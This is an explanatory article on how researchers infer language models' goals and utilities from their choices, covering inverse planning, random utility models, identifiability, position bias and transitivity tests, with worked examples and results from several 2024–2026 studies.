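# Fitting inverse planning and bounded rational choice models to language model agents

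## What it means to infer goals from behaviour

Inverse planning is a way to estimate an agent's goals from its actions. A researcher models how goals and beliefs lead to actions, including mistakes, and then infers which goals would make the recorded actions likely. Models of bounded rational choice apply the same reasoning to single decisions. In these models, the chooser tends to pick the better option but sometimes misses it because of noise, haste or limited foresight. Cognitive scientists and economists developed these methods to study people, and researchers have recently also fitted them to language models and to the software agents that run on language models.

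The tools come from several fields. Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli give rise to sensations, contributed the idea of noisy comparison. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone proposed that a person judging which of two stimuli is stronger compares two impressions that vary from one occasion to the next. Econometricians such as Jacob Marschak, Daniel McFadden and Charles Manski applied this idea to choices between goods, with the value of a good replacing the strength of a stimulus. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies their approach to a language model's choices from a menu. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that trains agents with numerical rewards, extended the tools to long sequences of actions. Recovering the rewards from the behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Cognitive scientists have proposed that people solve the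 same inverse problem whenever they infer someone's intentions from an action or a remark, and *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) draws this parallel explicitly.

Safety researchers need to know an AI system's goals as well as its picture of the world, Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), because a system that represents an earthquake as having happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal. Asking the system is easy but unreliable. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three failures in which a model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. Outsiders often can't inspect a model's internals either. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), Ku, Campbell and colleagues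 note that companies withhold the training data and weights of many leading systems, which leaves behaviour as the only evidence. Psychologists had to rely on behaviour in much the same way before they had modern tools for observing the brain.

### Agents, policies and forward models

A language model agent is a language model that chooses actions in an environment over one or more steps, with a fixed prompt and fixed tools. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a simple agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They show OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a maze drawn as text and have it move one square at a time towards a goal square.

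The agent's policy is the probability that it takes each action in each state, here the probability of going up, down, left or right from each square. Arghal and colleagues estimated it by running the agent ten times on each maze and counting its moves. Probabilities read directly from the model's output would not show how often the agent goes a different way when it starts again from the same square, because by the time the model has finished its written reasoning, it puts almost all the probability on one move.

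A policy describes behaviour but doesn't specify goals. To relate behaviour to goals, a researcher needs a forward model, which calculates action probabilities from a goal. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a typical one. The agent has a goal and a belief about the state of the world, which it updates from what it observes. For each available action, the model estimates the cost of the best plan that begins with that action, and it gives higher probability to actions that begin lower-cost plans. The agent takes one of these actions, the world changes, and the cycle repeats.

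Inverting the model means running the inference the other way, from the actions to the goal. Bayes' rule does this:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The rightmost term comes from the forward model, so any mistake in that model affects the inferred goal.

A forward model represents goals as numbers. A utility is a number assigned to an outcome so that the agent chooses higher-numbered outcomes more often. A reward function assigns a number to each step, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. The researcher models the agent as pursuing the discounted sum of these numbers, in which later steps count for less. In the maze, a reward function might give 1 for stepping onto the goal square and 0 for every other step.

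The behavioural model is the assumed rule that turns an agent's utilities and beliefs into choice probabilities, allowing for the agent's errors and limits. It usually contains a parameter called precision, which measures how closely choices follow the modelled values. If the model describes errors poorly, a researcher can mistake them for preferences. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, when asked to count the letters in a list, was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and only 17% if it was 29. They attribute the gap to training on text, where the number 30 is more common. An observer whose behavioural model left out this effect might wrongly infer that GPT-4 prefers the number 30.

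### A worked example

Suppose an assistant books flights for ten requests. Each time, it chooses between two flights that differ only in price, and it picks the cheaper one in eight cases. We compare two hypotheses about its goal. If it aims to save money, the behavioural model predicts that it picks the cheaper flight 90% of the time and the more expensive one by mistake the other 10%. If it is indifferent to price, it picks the cheaper flight half the time.

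The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed choices if that hypothesis is true. For saving money this is 0.9⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.0043. For indifference it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. The observed choices are therefore 4.4 times as probable under saving money as under indifference.

The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the observer sees any choices, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. With even priors, the posterior probability that the assistant aims to save money is 0.82. An observer who knows that one assistant in five aims to save money would start at 0.2 and end at 0.52.

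The assumed error rate matters even more than the prior. If we assume that the money-saving assistant slips in only 1% of cases, its likelihood falls to 0.99⁸ × 0.01², about 0.00009, and the same ten choices now favour indifference by more than ten to one. An assistant that slips so rarely would be very unlikely to choose the more expensive flight twice, so an observer who assumes this error rate must reject the money-saving explanation.

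Researchers usually fit a model by searching for the parameter values that make the data most likely, a method called maximum likelihood, rather than by comparing two fixed hypotheses. If the probability of choosing the cheaper flight is the free parameter, the best value here is 0.8. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, advise summing the logarithms of the choice probabilities, since a product of many small numbers can round to zero on a computer.

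### Too few data, or the wrong kind

An estimate of 0.8 from ten choices has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.44 to 0.97, which includes indifference (0.5). If the assistant picked the cheaper flight in 800 of 1,000 requests, the interval would narrow to about 0.77 to 0.82. This uncertainty is estimation error, which shrinks with more data of the same kind.

If the cheaper flight in every pair also had lower emissions, an assistant that saves money and one that cuts emissions would make the same choices. The two hypotheses would have equal likelihoods however many requests we observed, so the posterior would stay equal to the prior. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would fix it uniquely, so the assistant's relative concern for money and emissions is not identifiable from these pairs. To distinguish the two hypotheses, we would need pairs in which the cheaper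 flight has higher emissions.

Some ambiguities remain under any choice of flights. For example, the model predicts the same choices if every utility is doubled and the precision is halved. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) removes this ambiguity by convention, setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. The precision then has a definite value, but only relative to that scale, and Helzner warns against comparing it across studies with different sets of outcomes.

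Researchers check for this problem with parameter recovery. They simulate choices with known parameters, fit the model to those choices, and compare the fitted parameters with the known ones. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* (Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues, 2026) tested a model of how people value rewards, punishments and efforts this way. The model has a separate precision-like slope for each of three tasks, and the paper states that the overall scale of values and slopes is arbitrary. Across 1,000 simulated participants, the correlation between true and recovered slopes was 0.91 for rating items, 0.57 for accepting or declining a trade-off, and 0.04 for choosing between two items. For the quantities of interest, each participant's average valuation of each category, the correlations were between 0.88 and 0.91. The same fit can recover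 some parameters well and others hardly at all, so a good overall fit doesn't show that any particular parameter estimate is accurate.

A failed recovery can have several causes. Wilson and Collins list two common ones, a bug in the code and an experiment with too little power. Simulating many more choices helps distinguish estimation error from non-identifiability, because only estimation error shrinks with more data. They add that even a successful recovery is a best case, since real behaviour comes from a more complicated process than the model. Recovery can also depend on the parameter's true value. In their example, a simulated player chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines, and the fit recovers precision best when it is between 1 and 10. Players with very high precision almost always choose the machine that looks better, so their choices carry little information about how high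 their precision is.

Identifiability means that unlimited data would determine a model's parameters, but a limited number of choices may still leave them uncertain. Helzner first fits a model to choices whose outcomes have no stated probabilities, so different combinations of beliefs and utilities can explain the same choices. Adding lotteries with stated probabilities makes the utilities identifiable in principle. In simulations with the same total number of choices, however, adding the lotteries narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1%.

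A parameter is partially identified when unlimited data would narrow it to a set of values but not to a single one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a medical example in which the observer knows the system's goal but not its beliefs about the world. The system chooses between treatments A and B to achieve a good outcome as often as possible. It has learned the exact effects of both in its training population, where A succeeds in 60% of cases and B in 40%. Doctors then want to use it on patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level. Two causal models fit the training data exactly. In one, A would succeed in 80% of the new patients and B in 20%. In the other, A would succeed in 40% and B in 80%. The observer cannot tell which model the system uses, and so cannot predict its choice. From the training data, the observer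 can still conclude that the system's estimate of A's advantage over B lies between −0.4 and 0.8, whereas without data it could lie anywhere from −1 to 1.

### Three readings of a fitted utility

Even when a utility is precise and identifiable, it may be unclear what it represents. Economists have argued about this for decades. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) defend mentalism, the view that a utility function represents a real state of the person, which is unobservable but as real as an electron. Behaviourists hold that the function only re-describes the person's choices. For language models, it helps to add a third reading between these two. A fitted utility may then summarise past choices, predict choices in new settings, or describe something inside the system.

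A summary of behaviour has to be compact as well as fit the data. Wilson and Collins show why with a model that has one parameter per choice, each set to the choice the person made. It fits perfectly but cannot predict new choices. Researchers usually guard against this by testing the fitted model on held-out choices, which they did not use to fit it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries or rival policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, which is strong evidence that a single ranking underlies each model's answers to questions of this form.

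To predict behaviour in new settings, the same utilities must work in situations unlike the one that produced them. Zhou and Ackerman also tested this, by offering the models outcomes they had ranked high or low as a prize for good writing. Judges preferred the work done for the higher-ranked prize in 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to write better, since work done after simply urging them to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons. High accuracy on held-out choices therefore supports using the utilities to summarise the models' choices, but does not test whether they predict behaviour in new settings.

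The inner reading needs a different kind of evidence, because different processes can produce the same choices. Dietrich and List borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who prefers large apples at home takes the medium one from a bowl with a large, a medium and a small apple. When the large apple is missing, the guest takes the small one. No single ranking of the apples fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, or may have preferences over apples in their social context, and both accounts can fit every choice at the table. Dietrich and List would look for further evidence in new choice situations, in what the guest says, and in other psychological data.

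When a language model's weights are available, researchers can also examine and alter its internal activity. Chalmers describes a study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and decoded from its activity whether a given square held a black or a white piece. Decoding alone doesn't show that the network uses this information. The researchers then changed the activity from the pattern for black to that for white, and the network made moves that suited the altered board. The equivalent for a utility would be an internal pattern that tracks the fitted values and, when altered, shifts the choices. Such a finding would not require the system to have a mind. Chalmers allows that a thermostat has a goal, in the thin sense that it aims at a set temperature.

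Some philosophers would deny that the inner reading requires anything more than a good explanation of behaviour. According to interpretationism, which *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies to language models, a system has beliefs and desires roughly if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. Chalmers replies that purely behavioural programmes have gradually lost favour, and that looking only at how a system uses an internal state often leaves its content indeterminate. This dispute need not be settled before assessing a utility fitted to one task, because interpretationists have to make sense of the system's behaviour as a whole and would also want to know whether the utility explains its behaviour in other tasks.

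## Utility differences from choice frequencies

The simplest way to fit utilities to a language model is to use its repeated choices between two options. If the model always picks flight A over flight B, we learn only that it ranks A higher. If it picks A 73% of the time, we also learn something about how much higher, provided we assume a reason why it sometimes picks B.

In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value u, to which random noise ε is added on each occasion, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes the noise as an error term or an unobservable part of utility, so it can stand for real randomness in the chooser or for steady influences that the researcher left out.

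The agent chooses option A when u_A + ε_A is greater than u_B + ε_B, or equivalently when the noise difference ε_B − ε_A is less than the utility difference u_A − u_B. The probability of choosing A is the probability that this happens, so once we assume a distribution for the noise, we can convert a choice frequency into a utility difference.

### Gumbel noise and Gaussian noise

The usual assumption is Gumbel noise, which has a single peak and a longer tail on the right. The probability that it falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)). *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* includes a full proof that this noise produces the softmax rule. First hold ε_A at one value. A beats a rival j if ε_j is below u_A − u_j + ε_A, and the Gumbel formula gives the probability of that. Because the noise terms are independent, the probability that A beats every rival is the product of these terms. Then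 average the product over all values of ε_A. Writing t for exp(−ε_A) reduces the average to the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/K, where K is the sum of exp(u_j − u_A) over all options, including A. Therefore

P(A) = 1/K = exp(u_A) / Σ exp(u_j)

The psychologist Duncan Luce had derived the same rule in 1959 from the principle that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available. McFadden later used the rule in the conditional logit model, in which an option's value depends on its measured attributes.

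With two options, the rule rearranges to u_A − u_B = ln(P(A)/P(B)). If the model picks A 73% of the time, the gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The utilities could be 1 and 0, or 101 and 100, because adding a constant c to every utility multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(c), which cancels. Choices therefore determine only utility differences. Researchers set the zero point by convention, and also the unit, which depends on the assumed amount of noise.

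Thurstone's model uses Gaussian noise instead. The difference between two Gaussian noise terms is also Gaussian, so

P(A) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ² is the variance of each option's noise. The same choice frequencies now give different gaps:

| Share choosing A | Utility gap, Gumbel noise | Utility gap, Gaussian noise with variance 1 per option |
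|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.81 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.29 |

Changing the unit cannot make the two columns agree, because the utility gap at 99% is 4.6 times the gap at 73% under Gumbel noise but only 3.8 times under Gaussian noise. Choice data seldom show which noise distribution is right. If a model picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, it should pick A over C in 98.8% of choices under Gumbel noise and 99.5% under Gaussian noise. It would take many hundreds of answers to tell these apart. Comparisons between very large gaps therefore depend heavily on the assumed noise, but the order of the options usually doesn't.

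### Five hundred outcomes on one scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used Thurstone's model to rank 500 outcomes for each of 23 language models. The outcomes are short texts describing anything from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt presents two outcomes, asks "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allows only the answers A and B. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at a sampling temperature of 1, and they repeated every pair with the order reversed.

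The fit gives each outcome a mean, which is its utility, and a variance, which allows for inconsistency in how the model judges that outcome. A large variance moves the choice probabilities in all of an outcome's comparisons closer to 50%. If two means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the outcome with the higher mean 76% of the time. If one variance rises to 9, the figure drops to 62%.

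Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so asking about every pair would be expensive. Mazeika and colleagues started with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted the utility model to the answers. They then repeatedly asked about a batch of new pairs and refitted the model. For each batch, they looked for pairs whose fitted means were close together, since the answers to these are uncertain, and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons so far. This procedure gave more accurate utilities than asking the same number of questions about random pairs.

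More capable models gave more coherent answers. Their fitted utilities predicted held-out preferences more accurately, and they were more decisive. They produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. The researchers mostly plotted these trends against scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so they reflect general capability as well as size. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest.

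The held-out test supports a narrower claim than Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that value systems have emerged in language models. It reduces each pair to a winner and a loser, so it checks the order of the outcomes but not the sizes of the utility gaps between them. It also leaves open whether one utility function suffices and whether that function predicts behavior. The rankings were robust to superficial changes, at least in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, where they correlated strongly across seven languages, different option labels, and prompts with typing errors or long software logs.

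Some of the paper's most striking numbers depend on the sizes of the utility gaps. To compare lives saved in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve U = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives, then calculated which numbers of lives had equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a), so a rate of ten requires a utility gap of only 2.3a. When a model's answers hardly depend on the number of lives, a is small, and even a slight preference between countries produces a large exchange rate.

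Order effects are also hard to interpret. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered A whichever option came first, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that the model expresses indifference by always answering A. They pool the answers from both orders, which turns such a pair into a 50–50 preference, and found that this improved held-out accuracy for many models. But a fixed bonus for the label A would produce the same pattern, since it would change the answer only when the two options were close in utility.

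### Reading the gap from a single token

When a model answers with one token, researchers can sometimes avoid sampling. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* treats the logits as utilities. At a sampling temperature of 1, if A's logit is 1 higher than B's, the model picks A about 73 times for every 27 times it picks B. Sampling from these probabilities is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to each logit and taking the highest total, so researchers don't have to guess the noise distribution.

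The logits also carry far more information than a few answers. Suppose we ask the same question 20 times and the true probability of A is 73%. The estimated gap then has a standard error of about 0.5, half the size of the gap itself, and reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 2,000 answers. The problem is worse for lopsided choices. If the true probability is 99%, all 20 answers will be A 82% of the time, and the best-fitting gap is then infinite. One pass through the model gives the exact logits in either case. This advantage disappears if the model reasons in writing before it answers, as the maze agent of Arghal and colleagues did. Researchers then have to count choices over repeated runs.

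The match between logits and random utility holds for any next token, including a choice between "a" and "the". It can't by itself show that a model has economic preferences. For that, the gaps have to follow the content of the options in a regular way. The researchers tested this with investment portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. They read logits from seven models with public weights and sampled answers from five proprietary ones, mostly 20 to 50 times per menu. Six checks, each scored from 0 to 1, gave these averages:

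| Check | Requirement | Range across the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The answer is one of the options | 0.76–1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Identical portfolios are equally likely | 0.00–0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Higher return with lower risk wins | 1.00 |
| Transitivity | Pairwise choices form no cycles | 0.86–1.00 |
| Continuity | Gradual changes in a portfolio pass through indifference | 1.00 |
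| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A clearly worse third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.12–0.92 |

Within one prompt, the softmax rule guarantees the last requirement, Luce's principle, but adding a third option changes the prompt, so the model recomputes all its logits. In a comparison that scores 0.12, adding the worthless option changed the odds between the other two about fifteenfold. The models thus ranked portfolios sensibly, but the strength of their preferences depended on which other options were offered.

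The low reflexivity scores come from position bias. In further tests on the seven open models, position never determined the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It determined 14% of choices that traded return against risk and 42% of choices between portfolios with equal fitted utility. These results fit a position bonus that decides near-ties, so explaining them doesn't require the strategy for expressing indifference that Mazeika and colleagues describe.

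The estimated utilities depend on how researchers correct for the bonus an option gets from coming first. Suppose the true utility gap between two options is 1 and coming first adds 3 to an option's logit. The model then picks the better option 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. Pooling the answers gives 55%, which the softmax rule converts into a gap of only 0.2. Averaging the logit gaps from the two orders, 4 and −2, gives the correct value of 1. The portfolio study averaged logit gaps for its open models. *Utility Engineering* pooled the answers, which understates the utility gaps wherever position bias is strong.

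To estimate risk aversion, the researchers assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ has the value

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

Here β measures risk aversion, not precision. The regression modelled the logit gap as κ times the difference in V and estimated both κ and β. All twelve models were risk averse, with β between 0.0031 and 0.0114. Given a choice between a safe portfolio (6% return, 10% standard deviation) and a risky one (12% return, 30% standard deviation), the fitted values imply that Qwen 3 (8B), the least risk-averse model, would choose the risky portfolio 73% of the time. Ministral 3 (8B), the most risk-averse, would choose it 40% of the time.

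These estimates depend on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers presented the same numbers in a more compact layout, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. Llama 3.1 (8B)'s β fell sixtyfold, from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is close to indifference to risk. This change is much larger than the differences between the twelve models under the main prompt, which were less than fourfold. The standard errors, at most 0.0004 for these estimates, do not include this variation across prompts. Asking four models to reason first lowered β in two and raised it in the other two.

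The estimator works well when a model has a utility of the assumed form. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow the formula with β set to 0.0001 in one version and 0.0045 in another, then estimated β from new menus. They recovered 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both errors are about four times the reported standard errors, so the targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals, contrary to what the paper states. The errors are still small compared with the differences between prompts.

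### Putting a price on attributes

Portfolios have two attributes, but the same method extends to options with many. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave language models 240 choices between hotel rooms on behalf of a user. The rooms differed in view, floor, club access, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price. They fitted a multinomial logit, in which a room's utility is a weighted sum of its attributes and the softmax rule converts utilities into choice probabilities.

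Dividing an attribute's weight by the weight on price gives the willingness to pay for it, which is the extra price that would cancel its benefit. For GPT-4o, the weights on club access and price were 3.72 and −3.12 per standard deviation. A standard deviation is HK$566 for price and 0.5 for club access, which a room either has or lacks. Club access is therefore worth 3.72/3.12 × 566/0.5, or about HK$1,349. Doubling all the weights would not change this figure, so willingness to pay does not depend on the arbitrary unit of utility.

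For comparison, the researchers used a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. The estimates, in Hong Kong dollars, were:

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

Room prices ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200, so no choice involved a price difference above HK$1,600. Llama's figure for club access is an extrapolation that assumes each extra dollar matters equally.

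The models answered at a sampling temperature of 0, so their answers were almost deterministic. The noise in this logit is therefore mainly variation that the attributes don't explain across the 240 choices. The paper describes the noise as normally distributed, although a logit assumes Gumbel noise. The discrepancy has little effect on willingness to pay, because changing the noise distribution mostly rescales all the weights by the same factor.

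The room descriptions matter more. Removing the prompt's mention of the club's breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved the value of club access for all three models. A longer description of the harbour view nearly doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Swapping the order of the rooms raised GPT-4o's value for the view from HK$116 to HK$365.

Sometimes the fit fails completely. When Reusens and colleagues described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room. Its behaviour was perfectly predictable, but the best-fitting weight on price was infinite and the other weights had no definite values. With a business traveller whose company pays for everything, the estimate for club access rose to HK$92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. This is probably because the estimate is calculated by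 dividing by the weight on price, so it becomes extremely large as that weight approaches zero. Adding three examples in which this traveller had chosen the more expensive room made the weight on price positive, which would imply that Gemini preferred to pay more. The researchers treat such results as failures of the method, not as preferences. They left four smaller models out of the main analysis because of similar problems, including a tendency to choose whichever room came first.

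### The shape of the utility function

All these estimates assume a formula for utility, and two formulas can give the same answer for one choice but very different answers for others. For example, someone whose utility is the logarithm of money values a gamble with equal chances of $100 and $400 the same as a certain $200. So does someone with the exponential utility 1 − exp(−αx), if α is about 0.0048. But if the prizes are ten times larger, the gamble is worth $2,000 under the logarithmic formula and only $1,144 under the exponential one. We therefore can't determine which formula to use from choices about the first gamble alone.

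Wang, Li and Chen (2025) compared about ten families of utility function in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*. They asked six language models with seven or eight billion parameters to choose between lotteries with stated prizes and probabilities. For each family, they used a logit to convert the difference in the lotteries' expected utilities into a choice probability, and fitted the parameters by Bayesian inference. They then tested the fitted utility models on held-out choices.

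Even the best family predicted some models' choices poorly. Its accuracy was 94% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 83% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, but only 60% for a Llama model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, where guessing would give 50%. No single family was best for all six models, and the best-fitting curves often lacked the steadily diminishing value of money that economists usually assume. A standard questionnaire did not reveal these differences, since all six models scored as average in risk tolerance. Wang and colleagues warn against interpreting a fitted utility function before checking that it predicts the model's choices. For example, a risk-aversion parameter fitted to the distilled model would describe a formula that barely predicts what the model chooses.

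Language models that are best fitted by different utility formulas may not differ in their attitudes to risk. The Epstein–Zin formula, which economists designed for choices over time, fitted three of the models best, while a simpler formula with constant relative risk aversion fitted two. For a single lottery with positive prizes, both formulas rank the options identically if their risk-aversion parameters are equal. But they convert the same advantage of one option over another into different choice probabilities, so different parameter values fit the data best.

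Sampling settings can also distort those probabilities. Wang and colleagues used a common setting that discards the least likely tokens once the others account for 90% of the probability. When a model gives one answer a probability above 90%, the other answer never appears, although a logit model predicts that it occasionally should. The portfolio study avoided this problem by sampling from all tokens.

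## Whether one utility function fits a model's choices

A fitting procedure returns a utility for every option, even if no set of utilities could have produced the choices, so we need a separate test of whether a single utility function fits. The usual test is transitivity, which requires that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the chooser prefers C to A instead, no utilities can represent these preferences, because A's would have to be greater than B's, B's greater than C's, and C's greater than A's.

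### Transitivity when choices vary

Asking each question once is a poor test of whether a model's choices fit one utility function. Suppose a model has well-defined utilities and follows the softmax rule, picking A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. It then picks A over C 69% of the time, and three single answers form a cycle in 22% of cases. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports transitivity violation rates for language models acting as judges: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Random choice between options of similar utility could produce rates like these, even if each model has a single utility function.

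Researchers apply transitivity to choice probabilities. Suppose a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least half the time too. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the probability of picking A over C to be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities.

| P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Weak | Strong |
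|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.90 | Holds | Holds |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 | Holds | Fails |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.40 | Fails | Fails |

The bottom row is a majority cycle, in which each option loses to another more often than not. In the middle row, the options have a clear order, but A's advantage over C is too small.

If every option has independent noise with the same distribution, strong transitivity must hold. The utility gap between A and C is the sum of the A–B and B–C gaps, so it is at least as large as either, and a larger gap means a higher choice probability. The softmax rule is stricter, because the odds of choosing A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. If those two choices have probabilities 0.7 and 0.8, A must be chosen over C with probability 0.90.

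### Seven models, four tasks

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested strong transitivity in seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Given two options, the models picked the US city with more people, the isotope with the longer half-life, the funnier joke, or the person a driverless car should sacrifice. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected human answers to such dilemmas. Each task had 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs. The prompts presented every pair in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

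The researchers ranked the items by their average win rate. For each triple of items ranked A, B, C from highest to lowest, they measured how far P(A over C) fell below the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C). Sampling error causes some shortfall even if a single utility function is correct. To estimate how much, they fitted an increasing curve that converts differences in average win rate into choice probabilities, then simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The observed shortfall was larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task.

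Every excess was still statistically significant when the researchers repeated the test within each combination of wording and order, so pooling different prompts does not explain the result. The median excess was about nine percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, where a single ordering is nearly adequate. The significance levels are approximate because the average win rate is a good substitute for utility only when the utilities are fairly close together.

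The control for labels is weaker than the control for order. The published procedure draws two letters for each pair of items and keeps them for every wording and both orders. If a model favours the letter A over Q, that bias would favour the same item in the pair every time. Across many pairs with different letters, this could look like intransitive preferences, and fixing the wording and order would not remove it. Chawla and colleagues did not repeat the test with fixed labels.

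### Unequal noise and majority cycles

Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong transitivity. This is true of Thurstone's model only when every option has the same variance. Suppose options A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. A almost always beats B, but C's large noise nearly hides the differences in means, so B beats C 54% of the time and A beats C only 58% of the time. Strong transitivity would require A to beat C almost always, so these choices violate it even though they come from a single ranking of the means.

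The rejection therefore does not extend to the Thurstone fit of Mazeika and colleagues, which gives each outcome its own variance. But it matters for studies that fix the variance. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits utilities to 12,500 comparisons between pairs of concepts and sets every standard deviation to 1, so its model requires strong transitivity.

A majority cycle would be evidence against both versions. With Gaussian noise, an option wins more than half the time exactly when its mean is higher, whatever the variances, so the majority choices must follow the order of the means. Independent noise with some non-Gaussian distributions can produce cycles, as in sets of dice where each die usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first.

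Chawla and colleagues describe one majority cycle. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favours sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The test results for the other models and tasks are average shortfalls, which combine cycles with cases like the middle row of the table above, so they don't show how common cycles are. The frequency of strong violations is also unclear, because the paper gives average rates of both 5.7% and 42% for DeepSeek-R1 14B on city populations.

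### Mixtures of orderings

A majority cycle can also arise when a model switches between orderings that are each transitive. Suppose a model ranks three options A-B-C on a third of occasions, B-C-A on another third and C-A-B on the rest. It then picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Condorcet described this paradox for majority voting in the eighteenth century.

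Chawla and colleagues propose that language models behave in this way because they learn from many authors and annotators with conflicting values. Their mixture model first draws an ordering k with probability π_k, then chooses item i over item j with probability

P = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)

Here θ_ik is the utility of item i in ordering k, σ is the two-option softmax rule, and α_k is the share of choices made at random, with equal chances for both options. The fit allows up to five orderings, and the researchers calculate the effective number from their weights π_k as exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k). This is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. The human Moral Machine data have weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which give an effective number of 2.57. Choices under the ordering with the most weight tend to spare children and pregnant women, while those under the second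 tend to spare doctors and executives.

The effective counts for the language models were:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
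| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The asterisks mark four fits that converged poorly, so their counts are unreliable. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single softmax model. The largest gains were on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

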